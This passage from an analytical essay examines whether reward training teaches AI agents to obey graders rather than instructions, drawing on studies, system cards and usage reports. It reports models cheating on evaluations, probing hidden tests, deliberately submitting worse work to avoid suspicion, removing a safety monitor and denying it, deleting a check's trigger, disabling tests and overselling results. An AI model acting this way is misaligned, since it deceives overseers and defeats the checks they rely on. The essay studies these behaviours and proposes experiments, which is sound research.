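Pyatkin and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that reasoning and obedience conflict. They trained some models from a base version, using a template that made them reason before answering, and others from a version already trained to follow instructions. The reasoning models did better on IFBench. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 53.7 with reasoning and 45.9 without. When training rewards a model for meeting constraints, longer reasoning may help it meet them.

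This supports the possibility, which *Physics of RL* leaves open, that following instructions is a habit that transfers widely and can compete with treating the grader as authoritative. The evidence is limited because IFBench and the training tasks both grade with short programs that check countable features of a text, so a habit of satisfying such programs would transfer just as well.

One prompt asked the trained model how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords, and six highlighted sections. The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never addressed the flower shop. The question and the constraints were all part of the instruction, but the checking functions scored only the constraints.

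That answer is an extreme case of a general tendency. Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 judge how well each answer addressed what was left, and it rated the answers from before training higher. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares models' answers on open-ended requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

To fix this, they added a second grader, a general reward model that scored every answer that earned anything from the constraint checks. If the score was above a threshold, the answer gained 1 point, and otherwise it lost 0.5. The model recovered to 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 86.1 on IFEval, but it scored only 30.0 on IFBench, losing most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. The formula also leaves an odd incentive, because an answer full of keywords with a constraint reward of 1 still earns 0.5 after the penalty, more than a thoughtful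 answer that misses the constraint.

### Checklists and chains of command

A short function can't check a constraint such as "don't alter the public interface", so developers can use a rubric instead. A model turns the instruction into a list of yes-or-no criteria, a judge marks the agent's work against each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the work meets. The criteria also need to be checked. WildBench, one of the benchmarks in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a rubric for each of its 1,024 user prompts, and people check the rubrics by hand to make it harder for the judge to take shortcuts.

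*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rubric for coding agents, with the same four criteria for every task. They cover gathering useful information, planning, avoiding errors, and following a prescribed workflow, such as writing a script that reproduces the bug. In one version, the agent proposes several actions at each step, and a judge that can see the task and the project's real fix picks the best. An attempt enters the training data only if its final patch passes the tests.

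A model fine-tuned on 500 such attempts solved more SWE-bench Verified tasks than one trained on attempts selected by tests alone, and it showed fewer of the unwanted habits. The rubric could reward good practice that a test suite can't detect. But attempts still had to pass the tests, so in the rounding conflict, an attempt that followed the instruction and failed the visible test would never reach the training data. This kind of rubric can teach an agent to respect a constraint that the tests don't check, but not one that conflicts with them.

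An agent may also receive conflicting instructions from different people. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In a March 2026 account of its approach to the Spec, OpenAI says models should follow a "chain of command" covering the Spec itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. To teach this, model trainers can write prompts in which these sources disagree. For example, a developer might forbid network access while a user requests a download. The grader rewards the response that obeys the higher-ranking source. The training set also needs prompts without conflicts, or the model might learn to ignore users.

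The formula from the rounding example describes what a reward-maximising agent would learn from this training. If training always rewards following the developer's message over a conflicting user message, then once the agent has the developer's message, the user's adds no information about the score. The agent has learned how well each source predicts the grader's score. A visible test is hard to place in this ranking of sources because it isn't a message, although the user may have written it. Unless the training set includes conflicts between requests and tests, the agent still has to work out which to follow.

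### How often a check must catch violations

In the rounding conflict, following the visible test earns 0.9 on average and following the instruction earns 0.1. Suppose the developers add a check that catches a broken instruction with probability q and subtracts a penalty L when it does. Breaking the instruction then earns 0.9 − qL, so following it wins only if

0.9 − qL < 0.1, or qL > 0.8.

The check must catch more than 80% of violations if L = 1, and more than 40% if L = 2. A check that only cancels the reward, like the one in the o3 number task, must catch about 89%. If the instruction is one of ten equally weighted items on a 1-point checklist, an agent that breaks it loses at most 0.1 points, so even a judge that catches every violation isn't enough.

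False alarms raise the share of violations the check must catch. If the check also penalises a fraction f of attempts that did follow the instruction, the condition becomes (q − f)L > 0.8. With L = 2 and f = 10%, the check must catch more than half of violations. The required share would be lower with better tests. If visible tests decided the score in 60% of conflicts instead of 90%, the gap between the two actions would be 0.2, and a check with L = 1 and no false alarms would need to catch just over 20% of violations.

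These figures assume that every violation is equally easy to catch. Earlier, a function that rounded halves up but returned 2 for the single input 2.5 earned 0.95. Suppose L = 2, and the check catches 90% of functions that openly use the wrong convention but only 30% of these special cases. The open violation now earns 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9, the special case earns 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, and the honest function still earns 0.1. The penalty deters the open violation, but the agent's best option is the special case, not the honest function.

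The same problem can arise within one update. In the group of eight, two attempts follow the visible test and six follow the instruction, with L = 2. If the check catches one of the two violations, the rewards are 1, −1 and six zeros. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives the uncaught violation an advantage of +2, the caught one −2, and the honest attempts 0. If the check caught one of the two at random, these advantages cancel out over many groups. If the uncaught attempt escaped because it hid its violation better, training reinforces hiding violations.

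Models can already adjust their work in case someone checks it. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The case doesn't show that a penalty taught the model to do this.

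### Reasoning from a written specification

Developers can also train a model on the rules themselves. In OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, the model first answers prompts that include the relevant part of a written specification, and reasons about how it applies. A judge with access to the specification selects the best answers. The model then trains on those answers with the specification removed from the prompt, so it has to learn to recall the rules. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the specification grades the model's answers.

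Deliberative alignment therefore uses on purpose, to make a model think about rules, the effect that went wrong in the perfect-labels experiment.

What the model learns to follow then depends on the specification. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The new version treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" as they take more consequential actions.

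An agent that followed this Spec would also treat an instruction as evidence, but of what a person wants. It would resemble the robot in Lavaland. In the rounding conflict, it would ask whether the request or the test better reflects the user's wishes, and it might decide that the test does. An agent that sides with a test is therefore not necessarily putting the grader first.

Inferring what people want has its own risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises models that follow instructions only literally, optimise "for immediate approval", or privately decide what someone "really" wants. When a request is unclear, the model should seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. Outcome-based training often discourages models from asking for clarification.

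Another rule is that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task shows signs of being a training run or an evaluation. An agent that obeyed this rule would have one less reason to behave differently when it thought it was being scored.

A written rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

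### The regress

Every method described here except pure imitation scores the agent's behaviour or selects examples of it. Constraint checks, rubrics, rankings and specifications all make the score depend on the instruction. If the checks are good enough, an agent that maximises expected reward will follow instructions closely, but for the same reason that it followed the visible test before. The instruction was weak evidence about the grader and training has made it strong evidence, but has not necessarily given it any authority of its own.

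Højmark and colleagues published one transcript in which a model has to choose between what the grader prefers and what users prefer. The model sides with the users because it expects graders to reward that choice. A test that measured only the choice would classify the model as loyal to users. The researchers picked the transcript as a clear example, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

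The two kinds of agent behave identically wherever the agent expects the grader to reward following the instruction. That covers all the training tasks on which the checks work. It may also cover much of deployment, if the agent believes that someone is monitoring it. The difference appears only when the agent's beliefs about the grader and the instruction point to different actions:

| What the agent believes | If the instruction has authority | If the instruction is evidence about the grader |
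|---|---|---|
| A reliable check will catch any breach | Follows the instruction | Follows the instruction |
| The check can't detect this breach | Follows the instruction | Breaks it if doing so raises the score |
| The grader rewards the breach | Follows the instruction | Breaks it |
| Nothing will score the work | Follows the instruction | Has no reward-based reason either way |

In the last case, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the approval a reward-seeker was pursuing is undefined. The agent might keep following instructions out of habit, or it might act on some other motive. Someone who used it only for routine work under close supervision might never see a difference.

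The flower-shop answer matches the second row because the model met the constraints that the program checked but didn't answer the question, which the program didn't check. However, the answer is also consistent with a narrow habit, since a model could learn to fill its answers with keywords without holding any belief about the program.

The regress means that rewarding obedience can't guarantee the right motive, but training doesn't necessarily produce the wrong one. If an assistant starts out mainly motivated to do what people ask, Geodesic's analysis implies that training strengthens this motive unless another one earns more reward. Without a check, an agent with this motive loses reward in every rounding conflict where the visible test determines the reward. A good enough check lets it earn at least as much reward as a reward-seeker, which removes the pressure in premise 4 but can't reverse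 the effects of earlier pressure.

If developers reward obedience from the start, they may therefore preserve a motive that the model already has. If they wait until long outcome-based training has taught the model to reason about graders, the same reward may mainly teach it what the new graders check. The model would then obey on tasks that resemble this later training, but its obedience would carry over poorly to other tasks.

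### Anti-scheming training

Anti-scheming training tries to stop models from covertly pursuing aims that conflict with those of the people they work for. Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalised significantly worse in Schoen and colleagues' 2025 study when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They call this preliminary support for their concern that a reward-seeking model may respond to alignment training by updating its beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings, without changing what it cares about.

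The regress would predict this finding, but there is another possible explanation. A model is more likely to notice a grader when a training task looks artificial, and what it learns from artificial tasks may transfer poorly to realistic ones whatever its motive. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the model's awareness of graders while keeping the training tasks the same.

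The released o3 followed the hint less often in the odd-or-even task, but this result is similarly ambiguous. Safety training may have restored some respect for the user's request, or it may have taught the model that graders penalize this kind of shortcut.

The grader gap could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could measure it in a model such as Tülu 3 before and after training on checkable constraints, using coding styles that the training never mentioned. If the constraint score rose and the gap shrank, the training would have improved compliance and reduced the grader's influence. If the score rose but the gap stayed the same or grew, the training would have improved compliance without reducing that influence. Pyatkin and colleagues measured only compliance and answer quality, so their results fit both outcomes.

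## Evidence from ordinary use against the argument

People who use coding agents can object to the argument about graders from experience. Developers have trained these agents heavily on outcomes, yet the agents mostly do what people ask. If training had taught them to put the grader first, users should have noticed. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this case at length in August 2026, about a model that had just cheated on a well-known evaluation.

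### One model in two settings

The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested it shortly before its release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave it more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

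METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy the task rules out. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had run with the same agent software. On one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's time horizon is about 11 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no attempts. METR trusts none of these numbers, and it warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

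OpenAI had to approve METR's text, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. In its system card, as quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

Nostalgebraist uses Sol almost every day and can't recall it cheating. He argues that a model that treated all its work the way Sol treated METR's tasks would be close to useless, because it would keep looking for answer keys that don't exist. Much of his use is discussion of software design, where it is hard to say what cheating would mean, but Sol also behaves well when he asks it to write ordinary code. Its more common fault is following the exact words of a specification when he meant something slightly different, or stopping because the wording is ambiguous. He often has to push it to delete tests that are no longer useful.

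He says OpenAI's safeguards have practically never interrupted his work with Sol, so they are probably not cutting off cheating before he sees it. He also pays attention to the commands it runs. He does see smaller faults, such as not mentioning flaws that the model has probably detected, or spending too much effort on details that are easy to check. This is one experienced person's recollection, from work that he supervises closely.

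### Signs of grading

Nostalgebraist suggests that models pursue reward in tasks that look as though they will be scored at the end, and behave differently elsewhere. A programmer's message in the middle of a project looks very little like a benchmark prompt, and he thinks most people could tell the two apart almost every time. On his account, the skills learned in training carry over to ordinary work, but the ruthless pursuit of reward mostly doesn't. He offers this explanation as a hypothesis that someone should test.

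His best evidence comes from changing how he presents a task. He has sometimes asked models, mostly recent versions of Claude, to raise a score, often one assigned by another copy of the same model using a rubric. They fixated on the score and found ways to raise it that didn't achieve what he wanted. He then removed the score, gave the model the rubric as a description of what he wanted, and asked it to use its judgement. The new results might have scored slightly lower, but they were much closer to what he had in mind.

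He describes this as anecdotal, and the comparison changed other things besides the signs of grading. A score also lets an agent try many versions and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts, and the judge's score is true quality plus an independent error, with equal variance. On average, half of the apparent gain from keeping the top-scoring attempt is error. An agent with no special interest in scores would get the same result if someone told it to submit the attempt with the highest score.

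*Chasing the Public Score*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that a visible score can lead an agent to exploit the grader in a workflow with a user. In the paper, users supervise an agent mainly by asking it to improve its score on a public file that contains the correct labels. In a preliminary task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels within ten rounds. However, the users had asked for a higher score, so the agents were following the user's literal request as well as the grader.

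A single agent could behave well in ordinary work and badly in evaluations without any change of motive. Let ρ be the probability it assigns to being graded, and suppose that following the visible test would then earn 0.8 more than following the instruction, as in the rounding example. Suppose the agent also places a value v on doing what the user asked. It breaks the instruction only if

0.8ρ > v.

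With v = 0.2, the agent sides with the test once it thinks the chance of being graded, ρ, is above 25%. On METR's tasks ρ is presumably close to 1, and in a conversation about software design it may be close to 0. Such an agent would obey its user in ordinary use and still treat the grader as authoritative whenever it expected one. Outcome-based reward alone would not produce v, so v would have to come from the starting model or from other training.

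Betley (2026), in *RL creates split personas*, proposes a different mechanism. When a task rewards hacking, the update teaches the model both that hacking is acceptable and that it is acceptable in situations like this one. Other training cancels much of the general lesson but leaves part of the conditional one. A toy calculation shows how this could work. Let the tendency to hack in context k be g + c_k, where g applies everywhere and c_k applies only in that context, and let every update move both by one unit. After A updates towards hacking on coding tasks and B updates away from it in assistant conversations, the tendencies are:

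| Context | Tendency to hack | A = 100, B = 100 | A = 300, B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks like those in training | 2A − B | 100 | 500 |
| Assistant conversations | A − 2B | −100 | 100 |
| Anything unlike either | A − B | 0 | 200 |

In this calculation, when the two kinds of training are balanced, the model hacks on training-like tasks and behaves well in conversation. With three times as many updates towards hacking, it hacks in conversation too. The calculation is crude, because real updates shrink as a behaviour becomes nearly certain. But it suggests that good behaviour in ordinary use could depend on how much of each kind of training a model gets.

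Betley suggests that a model's beliefs also vary with context, because it adopts whichever belief has led to reward in similar situations. In one incident he cites, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that an action would be an attack if its internet access was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A model's talk about what a grader wants might likewise be a learned excuse. Betley calls this idea very speculative and gives it about a 30% chance of explaining the reasoning that researchers have observed. The o3 experiments are some evidence against it, because the late checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned beforehand about its grader.

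For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. A comment on Betley's essay describes the resulting model as very reward-seeking but not malicious in general. Anthropic found that the model would act deceptively or harmfully if it expected this to raise its reward on the current task. It appeared aligned when nothing suggested grading, or when the rewarded action was also the one an aligned model would take. Training on hackable tasks can therefore produce an agent that looks much like the one nostalgebraist describes. But because Anthropic deliberately concentrated the hacks, the experiment is a poor guide to how far ordinary training goes in that direction.

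A narrow cue can control such behaviour. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. A user whose requests never resemble the relevant part of training could work with such a model for months without seeing anything wrong.

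### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

Nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes that reward has instilled from flexible pursuit of reward by how each responds to evidence. A reflex continues after the conversation has removed any reason for it. His main example is chatbots' stock phrases. Claude Fable 5 can explain accurately why a phrase doesn't work on a particular user and still be unable to stop using it. An agent pursuing the user's approval, or a judge's estimate of it, would drop the phrase.

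He also imagines a model whose training sandboxes all had the same weakness. It might learn one command that exploited the weakness and keep running it on users' machines, where it would have no effect. The behaviour METR saw was more adaptable. To extract information about a particular hidden test suite, Sol had to work out how that task was scored and design its submissions accordingly.

He argues that almost all the faults people meet in daily work are reflexes, in which the agent repeats something that once earned reward. If so, even the faults that break an instruction don't support premise 5, that the tendency to act on the grader carries over to new tasks.

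Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the metagaming study and worked on the grader-gap experiments, disagreed in the comments. He thought the essay gave too much weight to one person's experience, and that models fairly regularly hack rewards in everyday coding. He also cited the grader gap as evidence that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. Nostalgebraist replied that he already accepted this, and that his claim was about where it happens. Their remaining disagreement is about how common grader-directed behaviour is in ordinary work.

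Schoen also objected to the claim that skills carried over while misbehaviour didn't. Nostalgebraist had assumed that developers can't train software design directly because it is too hard to grade, so Sol must have become good at it through other tasks. Schoen answered that having models grade work against model-written rubrics seems to be standard practice. In that case Sol's helpful behaviour in design discussions may itself have earned reward.

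Another reader added that training may include realistic sessions with complicated rubrics. An agent that can't guess what such a rubric contains does best by being useful to the person it is working with. This would explain why agents behave well in ordinary use without assuming that they have a separate persona or that they treat the instruction as authoritative in itself.

### Why hidden tests favour literal obedience

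Nostalgebraist's most common complaint about Sol is that it takes him too literally. This is close to what the derivation predicts when the agent can't see the tests. In the rounding example, the instruction became the agent's best guide to its score once the visible test was gone. The same reasoning applies when an instruction's wording differs from what its author evidently meant.

Suppose a user asks an agent to round all prices to whole pounds, but the surrounding code makes it clear that they mean only the prices shown on screen. Let t be the share of similar training tasks in which the hidden grader enforces the exact words. If the grader otherwise enforces the evident meaning, the expected rewards are

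literal reading: t, and sensible reading: 1 − t.

The agent does better by following the literal reading whenever t is above one half, even if it fully understands what the user meant. Programs that check word counts or formatting have t close to 1. Rubrics written from the text of the request probably have a high t too. Tests taken from a project's real fix may have a lower t, because they reflect what the programmers wanted.

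Literal obedience is therefore weak evidence that an agent respects its user. An agent that inferred its user's wishes, as the robot in Lavaland did, would have rounded only the displayed prices. But a conscientious agent might also follow the instructions literally to avoid guessing.

Sol's other habits are harder to explain by training on test scores. Sol stops when a request is ambiguous, but an agent that does this would fail any test suite, so the habit probably comes from another part of its training. Its reluctance to delete old tests could be a reflex learned from penalties for tampering with them. That reflex would protect users from one kind of cheating even if reward were its only goal.

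### Reports from harder work

Ryan Greenblatt was much less favourable in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), which is based mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models oversold their work, skipped the difficult parts of large tasks, and often cheated on very hard ones. On some kinds of task he saw cheating well over half the time.

One of Greenblatt's examples is close to a conflict between an instruction and a visible test. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while waiting for something to finish. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt told it to remove them,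 it didn't fully do so and didn't mention this. He suspects it had noticed that the tests depended on the old functions, but allows that it may have been avoiding changes to the tests.

In another case, several copies of a model worked separately to raise a number, and Greenblatt had another copy combine their methods. One method was blatant cheating. The merging copy said so as soon as he asked, but it hadn't volunteered this, and he had already wasted time on the combined version.

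Greenblatt says his use is unusual because he gives agents difficult work that is hard to check and leaves them running for long periods. He expects fewer problems when people work closely with an agent on typical software tasks, so his account is compatible with nostalgebraist's. He also attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of motivations that did well in training, which is closer to a patchwork of narrow drives than to a general reward-seeker. He calls the overall pattern "apparent-success-seeking".

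In April he gave about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year. Digital Applied's account of the Claude Fable 5 system card describes one sign of improvement. When asked to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. The test measures a known weakness, where one would expect a developer to make progress first.

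### Rates in recorded sessions

Personal reports depend on who is using the model and for what. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and Transluce's own work. A language model judged each transcript against a detailed rubric for two behaviours. Overselling means giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or check without permission. Whenever the model judged a case severe, meaning blatant or seriously consequential, a second model argued against the verdict.

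| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The two columns differ so much that programmers in the two groups could honestly report opposite experiences. Experiences can also differ by chance. If 2% of sessions contain a severe case and cases occur independently, someone with 50 sessions has a 36% chance of having none.

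Some agents knowingly overrode an instruction. In one session, the user had invoked a workflow with several required steps. The agent reasoned that it should follow the workflow because the request was explicit, then decided the fix was too small to need it and skipped it. In another, an agent was told to coordinate other agents and not to write code itself. When an automatic check blocked it from making changes, it deleted the trigger for the check.

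These cases show that agents do disregard instructions in real work, but not that they do so to satisfy a grader. Agents usually justified the bypass as pragmatic or expedient, and they often bypassed the closest thing to a grader in the session. Overselling fits the argument better, because a person or model that reads only the final message may reward a confident one, but it could also come from a habit of sounding finished.

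One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Many other sessions had no check to evade, so the rate per session understates how often agents evade checks that exist. The judge may also have missed omissions, which are harder to spot than false statements. Nearly four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, and the breakdown by model lists only Claude models. The study therefore can't confirm or contradict what nostalgebraist says about Sol, and it provides little evidence about the models that have replaced Sol and Opus 4.6.

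### The dispute over metagaming

Transcripts might show whether agents think about graders in ordinary work, but nostalgebraist doubts that researchers can count such thoughts sensibly. A thought about scoring counts as metagaming only if it lies outside the task, and he objects that this depends on what the task's author had in mind. Two people might write the same coding request, one not wanting the model to think about grading and the other wanting it to consider how someone will judge the result. The model has only the text, and working out which person wrote it already requires thinking beyond the task.

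His main example comes from the late o3 checkpoint. In a multiple-choice question, the model had to judge whether a passage of text was part of a process by which developers oversee the model's behaviour. To answer, a model would probably have to reason about who was testing it and why.

Schoen replied that he had included that transcript to show how tangled the reasoning can get, and that other cases are clearer. In one, a model taking a test of its abilities reasons that it shouldn't cheat because something may be monitoring its actions. He agreed that the concept needs a better definition, and noted that the study had described metagaming as useful reasoning that does no harm in itself.

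Nostalgebraist's objection weakens any claim based on the amount of metagaming in one model, because a sensible attempt to understand a request and an attempt to discover what will be scored can both count as metagaming. The objection weakens comparisons between checkpoints less, because the checkpoints answered the same ambiguous prompts. It doesn't affect the grader gap, which measures the code a model writes.

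The researchers also found that the model often reasoned about graders when asked to fix bugs in a codebase, but almost never did so on very simple coding problems or single questions in a chat. This pattern fits the graded-episode hypothesis and the very low rates OpenAI found in deployment. Difficulty could also explain it, since a model has little reason to consider hidden tests when the answer is easy.

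### Three explanations

Two cases make it hard to object to the argument by claiming that outcome-based training generally leaves the instruction's influence intact. METR found that Sol used strategies that its tasks disallowed and adapted them to the way each task was scored. Transluce recounts that in 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Neither case shows which part of training was responsible.

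The argument might instead hold only in graded episodes. That would explain both the evaluation results and nostalgebraist's experience in daily work, and the model Anthropic deliberately trained to hack shows that such a model is possible. However, METR's tasks also differ from his in difficulty, length and supervision. A reader of his essay suggested that long runs without a person checking in may matter more than signs of grading. That reader had told agents to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and later found that they had disabled 15 tests and hard-coded the answers to 10 others. But an instruction to continue until every test passes is itself a sign of grading, so the example supports both explanations.

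Agents may also favour the grader everywhere, while users seldom see a conflict that would reveal it. Most requests don't come with a test that contradicts them, and a user who reads only the final message can miss the conflict when there is one. Greenblatt's asynchronous program, for example, looked finished until he tried it. But poor visibility can't explain everything. Transluce had a judge read the whole transcripts of 3,671 of its own sessions, and the judge found no severe monitor evasion. If the judge was reliable, the true rate is below about 0.1%, though nobody counted how many of those sessions gave the agent something to gain by evasion.

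Lower rates of misbehaviour in future models won't settle the question either. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, and would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. In a statement published after August 2026 about its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. It has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward misbehaviour.

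### The same task with and without signs of grading

An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving agents the same conflict in two settings. The tasks would resemble the rounding example, where a visible test contradicts the request. In the graded version, a templated message would introduce the task and announce a score on submission. In the ordinary version, a programmer would make the same request partway through a working session. Both versions would use the same code, test and wording of the request. They would also match in difficulty, run length and number of user messages, unless the researchers varied one of these separately.

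They would then inspect the code themselves, and show other programmers only the agent's final message to see whether they noticed the conflict.

| Explanation | Graded version | Ordinary version | What a user would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument fails | Agent follows the request | Agent follows the request | No breach to notice |
| It holds only in graded episodes | Agent follows the test | Agent follows the request | No breach in ordinary work |
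| Users seldom see the conflicts | Agent follows the test | Agent follows the test | Often nothing, despite a breach |

An agent might satisfy the test instead of the request because it thinks the user wrote the test and means it. Half of the requests should therefore add that the test is out of date and the agent should ignore it. An agent trying to do what the user wants would then follow the request in both settings. An agent acting on reflex would still satisfy the test in both. An agent pursuing reward would switch to following the request only where it believed the test no longer affected its score.

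The experiment can be small because every task contains the conflict. If agents followed the test in 30% of graded attempts and 10% of ordinary ones, about 60 attempts in each setting would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference as small as the one between Transluce's two rates of severe overselling (1.8% and 0.1%) would take roughly 500 attempts in each setting.

The ordinary version would be harder to build, because a capable model may recognise an invented programmer. Researchers could reduce this problem by continuing real sessions, with the users' consent, from the point where the conflict arises. They would also need to run both versions on several checkpoints from one training run. If the difference between the settings existed before outcome-based training began, it came from the starting model. If the model followed the test more often as training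 progressed, but only in the graded version, that would support premise 4 and limit premise 5.
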